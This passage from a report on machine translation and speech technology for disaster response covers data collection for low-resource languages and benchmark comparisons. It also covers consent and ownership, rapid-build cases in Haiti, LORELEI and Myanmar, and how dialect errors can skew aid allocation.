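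Taguchi and colleagues later had one native speaker of each of four languages check the first 50 sentences of FLORES+, the current version of FLORES. They judged 34 of the 50 translations correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, they tell people to move sideways and to organise the houses that are blocking the way.

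The sample is small and only one person judged each language, but Taguchi and colleagues also tested how such errors affect comparisons between systems. Models they trained on natural, high-quality Jinghpaw translations did poorly on FLORES+ but much better on a separate test with more everyday content. A developer who used only FLORES+ could have rejected the better model.

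## How can new data be made before a crisis?

For many languages, someone has to make data before there is any to clean, and this is far easier before a crisis than during one. The four main approaches are recording and translating with speakers of the language, mining existing material, generating synthetic data, and adapting a model trained on related languages. Most projects combine two or more.

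### Recording and translating with communities

Rashid's project in Bangladesh, *Oral to Web*, illustrates the work involved when a language has almost no written material. The corpus has about 107 hours of transcribed speech in 40 minority languages. The team prepared a fixed list of 475 words, 887 sentences and 862 conversation prompts in Bengali. Over 90 days, 16 collectors visited nine districts and asked 77 speakers to say the items in their own languages. A typical language took two collectors and two speakers about three days. Ten linguists spent four months transcribing the speech in phonetic symbols, or roughly one linguist-month per language.

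Speakers of every language worked from the same list of prompts, so the recordings also come with Bengali and English translations. The prompts cover helping an injured person, treating a child's diarrhoea and asking the police for help, but not floods or cyclones. A scenario on either would have been useful in Bangladesh, and 20 prompts would have added less than 1 per cent to the list.

Each language has between one and six hours of audio. Rashid cites research in which speech recognition became much worse with less than ten hours, so none of the 40 languages has enough for a dependable system of its own. Rashid expects the recordings to help adapt models trained on other languages, but building those models is future work.

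The African Languages Lab instead collects data through All Voices, a free phone app that lets people translate texts, record speech and vote on each other's translations. A leaderboard encourages them to keep going. Wang and colleagues designed the app so that people can translate between two African languages without going through English. A translation that passes the vote becomes a new text for others to translate. A sentence about boiling water could therefore be translated from Yoruba to Hausa and then to Kanuri, although a mistake in the Hausa version would carry over into the Kanuri.

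Collecting speech through an app requires no field trips, but it mostly reaches people who have a suitable phone and time to spare. The lab also runs its checks without native speakers for 73 per cent of its languages. The whole collection has 12,628 hours of speech, with 3,839 in Kinyarwanda, one in Tigrinya and none in Kanuri.

The lab pools the app's translations with existing collections such as film subtitles and web text, so the 15-point BLEU gain from training on the data doesn't measure the app alone. The small Llama model's average score rose from a very low 2.3 to 17.6, while Google Translate averaged 23.8 on the languages it supports. By the thresholds that Bansal and colleagues use, the trained model's output is usable in two of the 31 languages (Swahili and Sesotho), borderline in six and unusable in 23. A larger model would probably do better with the same data.

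### Mining existing material

Local radio stations often have years of recordings in languages with little written text. Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021), in *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, obtained archives from six stations in Guinea and sampled 142 hours, about a fifth of the total. The recordings were in French and more than ten local languages, with music, background noise and phone-in calls. The researchers used the untranscribed recordings to train an encoder, a model that learns to represent speech sounds from unlabelled audio, and compared it with Facebook's encoder, which was trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks.

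They also recorded 49 people saying 105 words and phrases, such as digits, names and "call that", in French and three Guinean languages. A small recogniser identified 88.0 per cent of them using the radio encoder, 88.8 per cent using the English encoder and 74.1 per cent with neither encoder. The radio encoder was much better for telling the three Guinean languages apart, with 79 per cent accuracy against 65 per cent for the English encoder, though that test had only 84 clips. A recogniser that chooses among 105 phrases can't transcribe a call, but it might handle an automated menu that asks whether the caller needs an ambulance or the fire service.

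Bilingual public documents are another source. McGiff and Nikolov (2025), in *SemiAdapt and SemiLoRA*, matched the Irish and English versions of school exam papers by the position of each block of text on the page. This produced 212,000 sentence pairs, and an official dictionary supplied another 601,000, most of them short. Together they almost tripled the team's data to 1.32 million pairs, but only 8,600 of those are medical. The method also requires a state that prints its exams in both languages, which few low-resource languages have.

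### Finding crisis sentences in ordinary text

A large general corpus usually contains some sentences about disasters, but they are hard to find. In *Translating Under Pressure*, Castaldo, Staiano and colleagues tried to find them for Italian and English in five steps.

1. **Collect examples.** They started with ITALERT, a set of Italian emergency texts with English translations. After removing duplicates and very short sentences, they had 498 pairs.
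2. **Search.** The researchers converted every sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, sorted the 498 examples into five groups and calculated the average of each group. They then compared 3.8 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, Wikipedia, news sites and other sources with the five averages, and kept the 50,000 closest.
3. **Label and filter.** They ranked the 50,000 by similarity, split the ranking into six bands and labelled 50 random sentences from each as being about a crisis or not, using a United Nations list of hazards. They cut the ranking where off-topic sentences began to outnumber relevant ones, which left 36,000 pairs. The filter is therefore a similarity cut-off based on 300 human labels, and they did not train a classifier for it.
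4. **Fine-tune.** They trained a small translation model on the 36,000 pairs, then trained it again to prefer simple English, using simplified translations that GPT-5-mini had written.
5. **Evaluate.** They ran automatic tests on 1,000 examples, and two translation specialists marked 500 translations.

The mined data did not make the translations more accurate, probably because the model already knew Italian and English well. BLEU fell slightly, from 41 to 39. The mined data helped in the next stage, when the researchers trained on simple English. BLEU fell to 7 when they trained the original model directly on simple English, but only to 21 for the model that had first learned from the mined data. That model's English was also considerably easier to read than the original model's.

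Simpler wording probably explains part of the drop in BLEU score, but human ratings also fell, from 95 out of 100 for the fine-tuned model to 83 for the simplified version. The specialists found 213 errors in the simplified translations, 161 of them minor, compared with 56 in the unsimplified ones. One simplified translation changed the "disastrous impact" of floods to their "impact". The study did not test whether people with limited English understood the messages or would act on them.

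The experiment took only about four hours of computing on one graphics card. But the method needs a large pool of sentence pairs, because it kept only about 1 per cent of the 3.8 million it searched. At that rate, the 5,000 or so Ewe pairs from the Ghanaian project would yield about 50. A language without large general corpora may also lack a model that can compare its sentences reliably. The method could still help by finding crisis sentences in English text, which is plentiful, for people to translate.

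### Synthetic data

A language model can write sentence pairs much faster than people can. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025), training on such pairs improved the NLLB translation model in every language pair tested. It improved an older family of translation models in five of seven pairs, but made them worse in Macedonian and Ukrainian, the two languages with the most data. Noisy examples seem to help a model that has had little training in a language, but can harm one already trained on better text.

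The approach needs a generator that can write the language. A synthetic Kurmanji corpus from a model that answers in Sorani would be useless or even harmful. Back-translation reduces this risk. Developers machine-translate genuine text in the low-resource language into English, then train a system on the pairs to translate in the opposite direction. The English may contain mistakes, but the sentences the system learns to write come from people. McGiff and Nikolov cite earlier work in which back-translation improved the translation of legal text into Irish. For emergencies, the genuine text could be health leaflets or local radio bulletin scripts.

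Some languages have a grammar book but almost no other text. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) had language models extract the rules, example sentences and vocabulary from such books and use them to write new sentence pairs. Fine-tuning on these pairs raised chrF++ by at most 8.8 points for Kalamang (Papuan), 5.3 for Tuatschin (Romance) and 3.3 for Mandan (Siouan). The synthetic data helped in 75 per cent of the set-ups for Kalamang and 59 per cent for Tuatschin, so a developer has to test several set-ups and needs some human translations to do so. Synthetic speech has a similar problem, since the invented recordings of street names helped only with the streets they covered.

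### One thousand warnings in five languages

CrisiLangs combines synthetic text with human translation. Gonella and colleagues started from more than 100,000 English warnings that a language model had written according to official guidance. Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of them, half about natural disasters and half about fires, explosions and attacks. One native speaker per language then translated the warnings into Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian, adapting the wording to sound natural. The team also replaced the American emergency number, 911, with the European one, 112.

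The English warnings add up to about 45,000 words. At 2,500 words a day, a reasonable pace for a professional, translating them into one language would take 18 working days. An agency could afford that for several local languages.

The team fine-tuned one model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on 800 warnings per language. It learned to write a warning directly from a description of events, so the warning itself is not machine-translated. The table compares the model's BLEU scores on 100 new events before and after fine-tuning. The scores are low partly because the same warning can be worded in many ways.

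| Language | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0 | 22.7 |
| German | 5.9 | 17.7 |
| Italian | 5.6 | 17.1 |
| Greek | 3.9 | 15.0 |
| Bulgarian | 3.5 | 13.8 |

Fine-tuning improved the scores in every language. Some of the gain came from length, since the untuned model wrote 173 characters on average and the human versions had about 300. The choice of words also improved. The evidence that people would prefer the new warnings is weaker, because the native speakers compared versions of the fine-tuned model only with each other.

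When the prompt also contained the official safety guidance, the Bulgarian speaker rejected every version of the warning for 13 of 50 events. Without the guidance, the speaker could always choose one. The BLEU scores did not show this problem, as they were almost the same for the two set-ups (12.8 and 13.8).

All five are official languages of the European Union with newspapers, schoolbooks and plenty of web text, and Llama could already write them to some extent. It is unclear how much 800 warnings would help with a language that has almost no data, such as Dinka.

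### Transfer from related languages

Much of what a model learns from Spanish also applies to Romanian. In *Universal Neural Machine Translation for Extremely Low Resource Languages* (2018), researchers trained a system to translate Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese into English, then fine-tuned it on 6,000 Romanian-English sentence pairs. The fine-tuning took less than two minutes and improved the translations a lot. This method used related languages with plenty of data, but Kanuri and its closest relatives have hardly any.

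Transfer without further training gives much smaller gains. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) describes tests in which language models received a few example translations, sometimes with help from a related language. The best chrF++ score was 30 for Konkani, an Indian language, and 24 for Tunisian Arabic. Both scores are higher than NLLB's but far below the threshold of 45. The best Tunisian result did not use the related language.

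Training in several stages also adds little. Thillainathan and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning*, trained models for Sinhala and Tamil this way with fewer than 100,000 examples and gained about 1.5 BLEU points over ordinary fine-tuning.

NLLB uses transfer on a large scale because it was trained on about 200 languages together. Lankford and Way (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for MT in Crisis Scenarios*, fine-tuned it on about 13,000 Irish and 21,000 Marathi sentence pairs from a set of COVID-19 texts. They compared it with a customised GPT-4 that could use uploaded documents but received no further training.

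| Direction (BLEU) | NLLB, untuned | NLLB, fine-tuned | Customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Irish | 29.7 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| Irish to English | 47.8 | 75.1 | 53.2 |
| English to Marathi | 19.8 | 26.4 | 19.0 |
| Marathi to English | 42.7 | 52.6 | 38.8 |

The Marathi result holds on all three scores that Lankford and Way report. The Irish result is less certain. From Irish into English, customised GPT-4 did better on the two scores other than BLEU, and the BLEU of 75 is hard to reconcile with their finding that a reader would have to edit more than a third of the words. That test had only 250 sentences. Lankford and Way also warn that the models may already have seen some of the test data.

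### What has replaced the 2024 result

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the same texts with current models. Later tests in other languages suggest that small fine-tuned models now often perform about as well as large commercial ones, rather than clearly better.

In the closest parallel, *AfriScience-MT* (2026) tested the translation of scientific texts for African languages and scored it with COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations. A fine-tuned NLLB was within one point of GPT-5.4 in 8 of 12 language directions and tied with it from English into Northern Sotho. Fine-tuning also closed the gap between types of model in *ReMova* (2026), where Gemma 4, a general language model, matched NLLB from English into Belarusian after both had trained on the same cleaned data.

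Specialised translation systems still outperform general models in some languages. *Precision over Scale* (2026) presents a Polish-to-Silesian system that outperforms open models and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) uses automatic scores to rank entries in an annual translation contest, and it places a seven-billion-parameter translation model first from English into Icelandic, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers more than 1,600 languages, reports that specialised models with one to eight billion parameters match or beat a general model with 70 billion.

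Large models are improving unevenly across languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), the score for Ethiopian Tigrinya rose from 0.58 with GPT-5 to 0.77 with GPT-5.5, while Kinyarwanda stayed at about 0.67. Bansal and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems on translating COVID-19 text from English into Marathi. All had BLEU scores between 12 and 16, and GPT-5.4 was barely better than GPT-4o. Lankford and Way's score of 26.4 is not directly comparable because they used different sentences. On a test of Irish grammar, *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), three native speakers averaged 90 per cent, and leading models, including GPT-5, scored lower.

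Fine-tuning is worth trying for an agency with a few thousand good sentence pairs. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) recommends NLLB as the default starting point for low-resource languages. An agency with no pairs has to use a commercial model or start by paying translators to create them.

### Costs and gains compared

| Route | Example | Main work | Yield | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
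| Community recording | Rashid | 90 days in the field, then 40 linguist-months | 107 hours in 40 languages | None measured yet |
| Community translation | Wang and colleagues | An app, volunteers and existing collections | Text in 40 languages, speech in most | 15 BLEU points, with all sources pooled |
| Mining speech | Doumbouya and colleagues | Permission from six radio stations | 142 hours, untranscribed | 14 points in language identification, none in recognition over an English encoder |
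| Mining text | Castaldo and colleagues | 300 labels and four hours of computing | 36,000 sentence pairs | BLEU 2 points lower, but safer simplification |
| Synthetic data | Ravikumar and colleagues | A grammar book and a language model | New sentence pairs | Up to 3.3–8.8 chrF++ points |
| Synthetic text with human translation | Gonella and colleagues | One translator per language | 1,000 warnings per language | About 12 BLEU points |
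| Multilingual transfer | Lankford and Way | Fine-tuning on 13,000–21,000 existing pairs | A specialised translation model | 7–27 BLEU points |

The gains were measured on different languages and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The cheap methods all depend on earlier work, such as translated parliamentary debates, a written grammar or saved radio tapes. For a language with none of these, the only way to begin is to pay speakers to produce data. About a thousand translated warnings would be a sensible first purchase, because an agency can fine-tune a model on most of them and hold back the rest to test any system it considers buying.

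### Consent and ownership

People who share their language can lose control of it. According to High Country News, an American magazine, Lakota elders spent years sharing cultural knowledge with a non-Native nonprofit that had promised to help preserve their language. The nonprofit copyrighted the material and tried to sell it back to tribal members in textbooks. In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council voted to banish the nonprofit.

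The dispute is over data sovereignty, the term Indigenous groups use for a nation's right to decide how others collect and use its data. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for free, prior and informed consent to the use of Indigenous cultural knowledge. Morgan Gray, a policy analyst at Arizona State University and a member of the Chickasaw Nation, told High Country News that a tribal nation needs complete information about how AI will use its data, time to consider the effects, and the right to refuse even when the purpose is good.

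There is little time to make new data after a disaster. In October 2025 the remains of Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in western Alaska. The day before the government declared a disaster, Prisma International, a company that combines AI with human translators, advertised for speakers of Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and other Alaska Native languages. Crystal Hill-Pennington, who teaches Native law at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, worries that companies could train AI on such translators' work and profit from it without involving the community again. If a Native nation has settled its terms for this work beforehand, it can refuse a bad offer without delaying the translation of aid forms.

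Existing projects handle consent differently. All Voices lets contributors withdraw, and Wang and colleagues restrict access to some data under agreements with the communities that supplied it. Rashid's team held meetings before recording, obtained informed consent, and showed each community the finished data for approval. The recordings are now on a government website with no access restrictions, and Rashid leaves community control and the right to withdraw for later. Withdrawal requests will be hard to honour by then, because others may already have copied the files or trained models on them.

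The Guinean radio stations gave permission for their archives but could not consent for people who had phoned in to their programmes. Doumbouya and colleagues describe all participants as adult volunteers, although the speakers in their recordings were aged 5 to 76. A project that records children needs their parents' consent as well.

A fair agreement should list the permitted uses, such as public warnings and emergency calls, and require new permission for anything else. It should specify who owns the recordings, the translations and any model trained on them, and who receives the income if they are sold. It should also specify who can speak for the community, what happens to recordings of a person's voice after they die, and how far contributions can be withdrawn once a model has been trained on them. The community should get working copies of the tools. This is practical with a fine-tuned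 NLLB model, which can run on a single mid-range graphics card owned by the community or a local institution.

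## What can be built in the first days of a crisis?

If a disaster strikes before anyone has collected data in the local language, developers have to work with whatever they can find. Building a first translation system took nearly five days in Haiti in 2010, which was very fast at the time, and seven hours in Myanmar in 2025. But checking whether such a system works is no faster than before, because it requires test messages, lists of place names and speakers of the local dialect.

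### Haiti's volunteer translators

The earthquake of 12 January 2010 knocked out Haiti's emergency services, but most text messages still got through. The US military, the main responder, did not understand Haitian Creole, so a small group of aid workers set up a free number, 4636, and recruited Creole and French speakers online, many of them Haitians living abroad. *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* (Munro, 2010) describes the service, Mission 4636. A volunteer opened a message on a web page, translated it into English, categorized it and marked its location on a map. Half of the messages reached responders in under ten minutes.

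Volunteers processed more than 40,000 messages in the first six weeks, or about 950 a day. The often-quoted peak of 5,000 messages an hour must have been very brief, since at that rate all 40,000 would have arrived in eight hours.

The volunteers used a shared chat room to solve problems that no dictionary covered. One asked about *akwatab*, and others worked out that it meant Aquatab, a water-purifying tablet. Another was looking for Thomassin, an area whose streets had no names on Google's map, and a volunteer who knew it well supplied the coordinates. When a message mentioned a centre treating burns, a volunteer recognised the centre as a cousin's hospital.

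Students in Boston ran a separate online map that became famous, but they handled only about 3,000 of the roughly 80,000 messages the service eventually received, according to *Crisis MT* (Lewis, Munro and Vogel, 2011). They did not speak Creole and typically took more than four hours to place a message on the map, partly because they had to wait for the translation.

Munro, who coordinated the translation, reports that responders credited the service with saving hundreds of lives. The 2025 survey by Lewis and colleagues gives an estimate in the thousands. The lower estimate is closer to what responders said at the time.

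### Microsoft's translator

On 19 January, a week after the earthquake, a Microsoft employee in the field emailed the company's translation team to ask for a Haitian Creole system. Adding a language normally took weeks or months, according to Chang's article on Microsoft's website, *Translator Fast-Tracks Haitian Creole*. Nobody on the team knew Creole, and they had no data. They built the system in 4 days, 17 hours and 30 minutes, as Lewis (2010) describes in *Haitian Creole*.

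The team was lucky that Carnegie Mellon University still had translated sentences from a speech translation project it abandoned in the 1990s. They added the Bible, Haiti's constitution, government documents and an online dictionary. Mission 4636 later supplied text messages with the volunteers' translations. WMT's *Featured Translation Task* (2011), the web page for a public translation contest, lists the data that these groups eventually shared.

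| Data | Supplier | Sentence pairs or entries |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary, news and medical phrases | Carnegie Mellon | 50,864 |
| Bible | Microsoft | 30,715 |
| Sentences and names from Wikipedia | Microsoft | 18,975 |
| Text messages | Mission 4636 | 17,192 |
| Online dictionaries and example sentences | Two websites | 6,108 |

The Bible was by far the largest source, at 850,000 words, but Lewis calls its language stilted and archaic. Only the medical phrases and text messages were close to what people needed to translate.

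Lewis's slides, *How to Build and Ship an MT Engine from Scratch* (2010), give an hour-by-hour timeline. The email arrived at 10:30 on Tuesday morning, and training started at 4:00 on Thursday morning. Later that morning, the team found that some of the Carnegie Mellon data was misaligned and had the two languages reversed. The first successful build, at 2:15 that afternoon, scored 22.94 BLEU into English, before linguists and Creole speakers began to help on Friday.

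Turning the model into a public service took longer than building it. Shortly after midnight on Sunday, a test translation into English read, "The united states believe this ideal right of chickens do the birth". The cause was curly quotation marks, which the software could not process. The team fixed this in just over an hour, and the service went live at 4:01, nearly 12 days after the earthquake.

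Spelling was harder to fix. The Creole word for "I" or "my", *mwen*, can be shortened to *m*, *m'* or *'m*, with or without a space before the next word. People also left out accents, and faulty encoding had turned some accented letters into question marks. For translation into English, the team removed all accents and expanded the short forms, both in the training data and in every new message. They couldn't do the same for translation into Creole, because readers would receive text without accents. Some months later, with around 150,000 training segments, the system scored 29.89 into English and 18.30 into Creole.

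These scores are weak evidence of how well the systems translate emergency messages, because the test set had 550 sentences from Carnegie Mellon and only 36 text messages. A better test came in March 2011, 14 months after the earthquake, when WMT asked contestants to translate 849 unseen messages in both raw and manually cleaned versions.

The volunteers translating for 4636 did not use Microsoft's system directly, although some used a simple dictionary-based translator that one of them had built. Lewis, who led the Microsoft work, examined 200 requests sampled from the system's logs with Munro and Vogel and classed about 5 per cent as related to relief work. They consider this a conservative estimate, but it is based on about ten requests. Some aid workers evidently used the system, but nobody measured how much it helped them.

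Haitian Creole was an easy case. Lewis, Munro and Vogel point out that the old Carnegie Mellon data was available within days and that Creole words have few grammatical forms. In many other languages, a single verb has dozens of forms, and a small corpus contains only a few of them.

### Rehearsing with surprise languages

In 2003, the US defence research agency DARPA gave teams a month to build tools for Hindi. Its later LORELEI programme tried to make this kind of rapid work routine. *LORELEI Language Packs*, by Strassel and Tracey, describes the data that the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive in Philadelphia, prepared for the programme. Packs for 23 "representative" languages covered many types of grammar, so that developers could train general tools in advance. Packs for 12 "incident" languages imitated the data that might be available when a disaster strikes. Some languages, such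 as Uzbek, had both kinds of pack.

| | Representative language | Incident language |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the language | At least 2 million words | At least 225,000 words |
| Parallel text | About 1 million words, partly translated for the programme | 300,000 words found on the web |
| Dictionary | At least 10,000 entries, partly checked by hand | At least 10,000 entries of varying quality |
| Labels for names and events | Yes | None for training |

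The tests simulated an emergency. The Linguistic Data Consortium picked a real disaster in a region where people spoke the chosen language, and all the training text had to predate the disaster. Teams received the pack encrypted and learned which language it was only when the test began. They submitted results at set checkpoints. After the first checkpoint, they received text written since the disaster, as a relief team would.

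The three main tasks were translation, finding the names of people and places, and detecting what kind of help was needed and where. The translation test used four independent human translations of the same 75,000 words. BLEU can then compare a system's output with all four, which makes it fairer to a correct translation that uses different words.

The LoReHLT tests, run by the US standards agency NIST, had one surprise language in 2016 and two in each of the next three years (NIST, *LoReHLT Evaluations*). The 2016 language was Uyghur. For 2018, the organisers shortened the test and cut the checkpoints from three to two (Huang, 2018, *Call for Participation*). That year's main test ran from 2 to 11 July (NIST, 2018).

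The 2018 languages were Kinyarwanda and Sinhala. *The ARIEL-CMU Systems for LoReHLT18* (Chaudhary, Dalmia and colleagues, 2019) describes what a team led by Carnegie Mellon did in that time. Before the test, the team had trained translation models on many languages at once so that they could adapt them to new ones. For Kinyarwanda speech recognition, they also used recordings in Swahili, the closest language with plenty of data. The parallel text in the packs was so badly aligned that they had to realign it, much as Microsoft had to repair its data in 2010.

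The packs had no training labels for names, so the team made their own. They had limited time with native speakers, who also had to translate keywords, transcribe audio and record sentences, so a program picked out the phrases for which an early model's predictions were least certain. The native speakers labelled those phrases and corrected the model's other predictions.

People who didn't know the languages also labelled text. Their screens showed each word in Latin letters with an English gloss, and gave hints such as a word for "Mr" or "river" that often comes before a name. By the second checkpoint, they had labelled 63 per cent of the team's 16,349 words of annotated training text.

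| Names labelled | By the first checkpoint | By the second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 891 | 7,570 |
| Sinhala | 567 | 2,958 |

The number of labelled names grew about sevenfold between the checkpoints. This measures how much labelling was done, and a system's errors don't fall in proportion to it. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute that year's main improvements in name-finding to better use of both groups of annotators, and the improvements in speech recognition partly to more efficient work with native speakers. This fits the experience in Haiti, where local knowledge solved problems that more text would not have.

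These tests were much easier than a real emergency in one respect. The organisers used a past disaster, so they could collect, label and translate the test data before the tests began, whereas a relief team on the first day of a flood has no such data.

### Myanmar in seven hours

On 28 March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck central Myanmar, and Chinese rescue teams joined the relief effort. Chinese developers built a translator between Chinese, Burmese and English on top of a large language model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. According to Chinese state media and the developers, the work took seven hours, and more than 700 people used the translator.

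That is about 16 times faster than Microsoft's work in 2010, but Microsoft had to find parallel text and train a model from scratch. The developers here started with DeepSeek's model, which could already produce Burmese text because it had learned some Burmese from its general training data.

No one appears to have published an independent test of the translator's accuracy. The number of users shows that people wanted a translator, but it doesn't measure how accurate the translations were. Google Translate already offered Burmese, so a useful test would compare the two on messages from the rescue work. The nearest evidence is Merx and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-V3 on health courses, which is a poor guide to Burmese and no guide to translation from Chinese.

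The translator also covered only one of Myanmar's many languages. For Jinghpaw, spoken in the north of the country, a team that built a translator in a day could not rely on the standard test to check it, because Taguchi and colleagues found errors in that test.

### What general-purpose models have changed

For languages that general-purpose models already handle, developers can have a first translation system within hours and spend the rest of the first days correcting it, instead of searching for Bibles and old dictionaries. This helps most with incoming messages, because translation into English is still much more reliable than translation out of it. Current systems translate Dinka badly in both directions, so a team working on it would still have to start by collecting text, roughly as Microsoft did.

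Building a translation system quickly doesn't guarantee good translations later. Machine translation of hospital discharge instructions into Haitian Creole still had considerable shortcomings in 2024, 14 years after Microsoft's first Haitian Creole system.

Place names remain a problem because translation software may treat them as ordinary words. *Crisis MT* describes an earthquake drill in Colombia in which the software translated neighbourhood names such as Puerta al Llano instead of leaving them alone. Current models may recognise more names but can still miss a small settlement or a local name. People who texted 4636 often used local names, such as *Okap* for the city of Cap-Haïtien. A prompt can include a list of place names if someone has already made one.

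A quick human check also has limits. If a native speaker finds no dangerous errors in 100 typical translated messages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 36 messages, the number in Microsoft's test, it could be 8 per cent. Checking 100 messages at two minutes each takes over three hours, nearly half the time it took to build the Myanmar translator. It also requires a speaker who is available that day and knows the dialect of the affected area.

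### What to prepare in advance

Lewis, Munro and Vogel proposed a "crisis cookbook" in 2011, a stock of emergency texts in English that volunteers could translate as soon as a disaster struck. Developers now need less of this material for training, but they still need it for testing, and aid workers can use the translated texts directly. For each language and major dialect in its area, an agency should have the following ready:

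- A few hundred realistic messages with human translations in both directions, including misspelled and mixed-language ones. The agency should keep them off the web, so that models can't learn them in advance.
- A list of place names with coordinates, local nicknames and common misspellings.
- A glossary of local words for hazards, injuries, medicines and relief supplies, which speakers of each dialect have checked.
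- A list of translators and dialect speakers, including people living abroad, with pay and working hours agreed. Lewis, Munro and Vogel note that translation skills transfer less easily from one crisis to the next than any other volunteer task.
- Finished translations of basic warnings, medical questions and first-aid advice. The health manual *Where There Is No Doctor* was already available in 75 languages in 2011.
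- A system that receives messages, passes them through a replaceable translation tool and sends them to a person for correction, as well as a phone app that works offline.
- Rules on who may see the messages, how to remove personal details and whether developers may reuse them. WMT restricted access to the Haitian messages because some personal details might have remained in them.

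## Which communities are served worse, and what do agencies do about it?

When software reads one community's messages less accurately than others', that community appears to need less help than it does. This mostly affects people who speak a dialect, write in an unofficial alphabet or use a language that is rarely written. Agencies have turned to machine translation, stricter rules for contractors and older methods such as radio. They have published much more about the speed and accuracy of their tools than about who gets help.

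### How missed messages cost a district its boats

Suppose a river floods two districts, and each district's residents send 200 urgent messages in total. Residents of the first speak the standard language, and the system finds 180 of their messages. Residents of the second speak a dialect, and the system finds only 100. An officer maps the 280 messages the system found and divides 28 boats in proportion, so the first district gets 18 and the second gets 10.

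People in the second district may also send fewer messages, perhaps because their phones have no keyboard for their language or because they expect nobody to understand them. If they send 100 and the system still finds half, the map shows 50 messages from them and 180 from the first district. Their share of the need shown on the map falls to 22 per cent.

| Situation | Urgent messages sent | Messages counted | Boats |
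|---|---|---|---|
| Both districts send 200 | 200 and 200 | 180 and 100 | 18 and 10 |
| The same, corrected for missed messages | 200 and 200 | 200 and 200 | 14 and 14 |
| The second district sends half as many | 200 and 100 | 180 and 50 | 22 and 6 |
| The same, corrected for missed messages | 200 and 100 | 200 and 100 | 19 and 9 |

The agency can make the correction if it has tested the system in each dialect. It divides 180 by 0.9 and 100 by 0.5, and gets 200 for both districts. But it can't correct for messages that nobody sent, so it needs other evidence, such as a count of flooded houses from aerial photographs.

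An overall score would not reveal the problem. When both districts send 200 messages, the system finds 70 per cent of the total. If developers improve it only on the standard language and it then finds all 200 of the first district's messages, the overall figure rises to 75 per cent, but the second district loses a boat. Disaster Recovery Journal's *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements* gives a similar hypothetical case, in which an ambulance service uses software to position its vehicles. Average response times fall, but they rise in a poor area that already waited longest.

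The error can also grow from one flood to the next if developers retrain the system on the flood's messages using its own labels. In the case where the second district sent 100 messages, 50 of them enter the new training data marked not urgent, so the system learns that half of the district's calls for help are unimportant. If it then finds only 40 out of 100 in the next flood, the district's share of visible need drops to 18 per cent. To prevent this, dialect speakers would have to read a random sample of the messages that the system ranked low and correct the labels before anyone trains on them.

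A 911 centre in Ohio may be an example of the problem of unsent messages. *LLMs in the Real World* reports that about 6.4 per cent of residents in the area speak English less than very well, but the centre used interpreters for only about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6 per cent. Some of these residents may manage in English or have a relative call for them, so the figures don't establish how many never call.

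### Epidemics and language readiness

Tin and colleagues (2024), in *Natural disasters*, counted 11,360 disasters from 1995 to 2022, about 400 a year. Asia had the most (4,390), and floods and other water-related disasters were the most common. Bansal and colleagues compared the paper's figures for the share of epidemics on each continent with their own tests of machine translation on COVID-19 text.

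| Continent | Epidemics as a share of its disasters | Languages with usable translation in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 32.2% | Arabic, Swahili and Lingala only |
| Asia | 5.6% | Hindi, Indonesian, Malay and several others, but only Khmer among the priority languages |
| Americas | 4.6% | Spanish and Portuguese |
| Europe | 2.9% | The most widely used languages |

Epidemics made up 10.6 per cent of disasters worldwide. If Oceania's share was similar to that of Europe or the Americas, these percentages imply that roughly two thirds of the world's epidemics were in Africa, the continent with the largest gaps in translation. The gaps are smaller for responders who only need to read incoming messages, for whom translation is usable in about half of the African languages.

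The comparison counts a small cholera outbreak and a pandemic as one disaster each. The translation test covers only pandemic text, so it is weak evidence of how well systems translate warnings for floods and storms, which are more common in Asia. It also assumes that responders work in English, which Bansal and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue. A French-speaking medical team in the Congo would need translation between Lingala and French, which the test did not include.

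### What is known about harm

Researchers have measured how often systems make transcription, translation and labeling errors. Harm to people is mostly inferred from those error rates. For example, the estimate of nearly two million extra triage errors in India is a projection.

The best-known accounts of actual harm don't involve AI. In 1987 a tornado hit Saragosa, a small Texas town where many people spoke only Spanish, and killed or injured 151 of its 183 residents, according to *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026). The one Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the official warning, but in a literal translation that failed to convey what "warning" meant. In December 2021 a Guatemalan family in Mayfield, Kentucky, was slow to act before a tornado because the alert on their phones was in English, Grist reports.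 In both cases language plausibly delayed people or put them at greater risk, but neither account shows how many people a better message would have protected.

Claims of benefit are no better measured. The call for papers for ACL's *First Workshop on Language Technologies for Crisis Preparedness and Response* (2026) credits language technology with saving thousands of lives in Haiti but gives no measurement, and volunteers did the translating there.

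No published study appears to have measured, for each language, whether transcription, translation or triage software changed who was rescued, how soon help came, or who received aid. The earthquake experiment by Ayvazyan and colleagues comes closest, but its participants were translation students who said what they would do, and residents in a real earthquake may act differently.

### Alaska, 2022 and 2025

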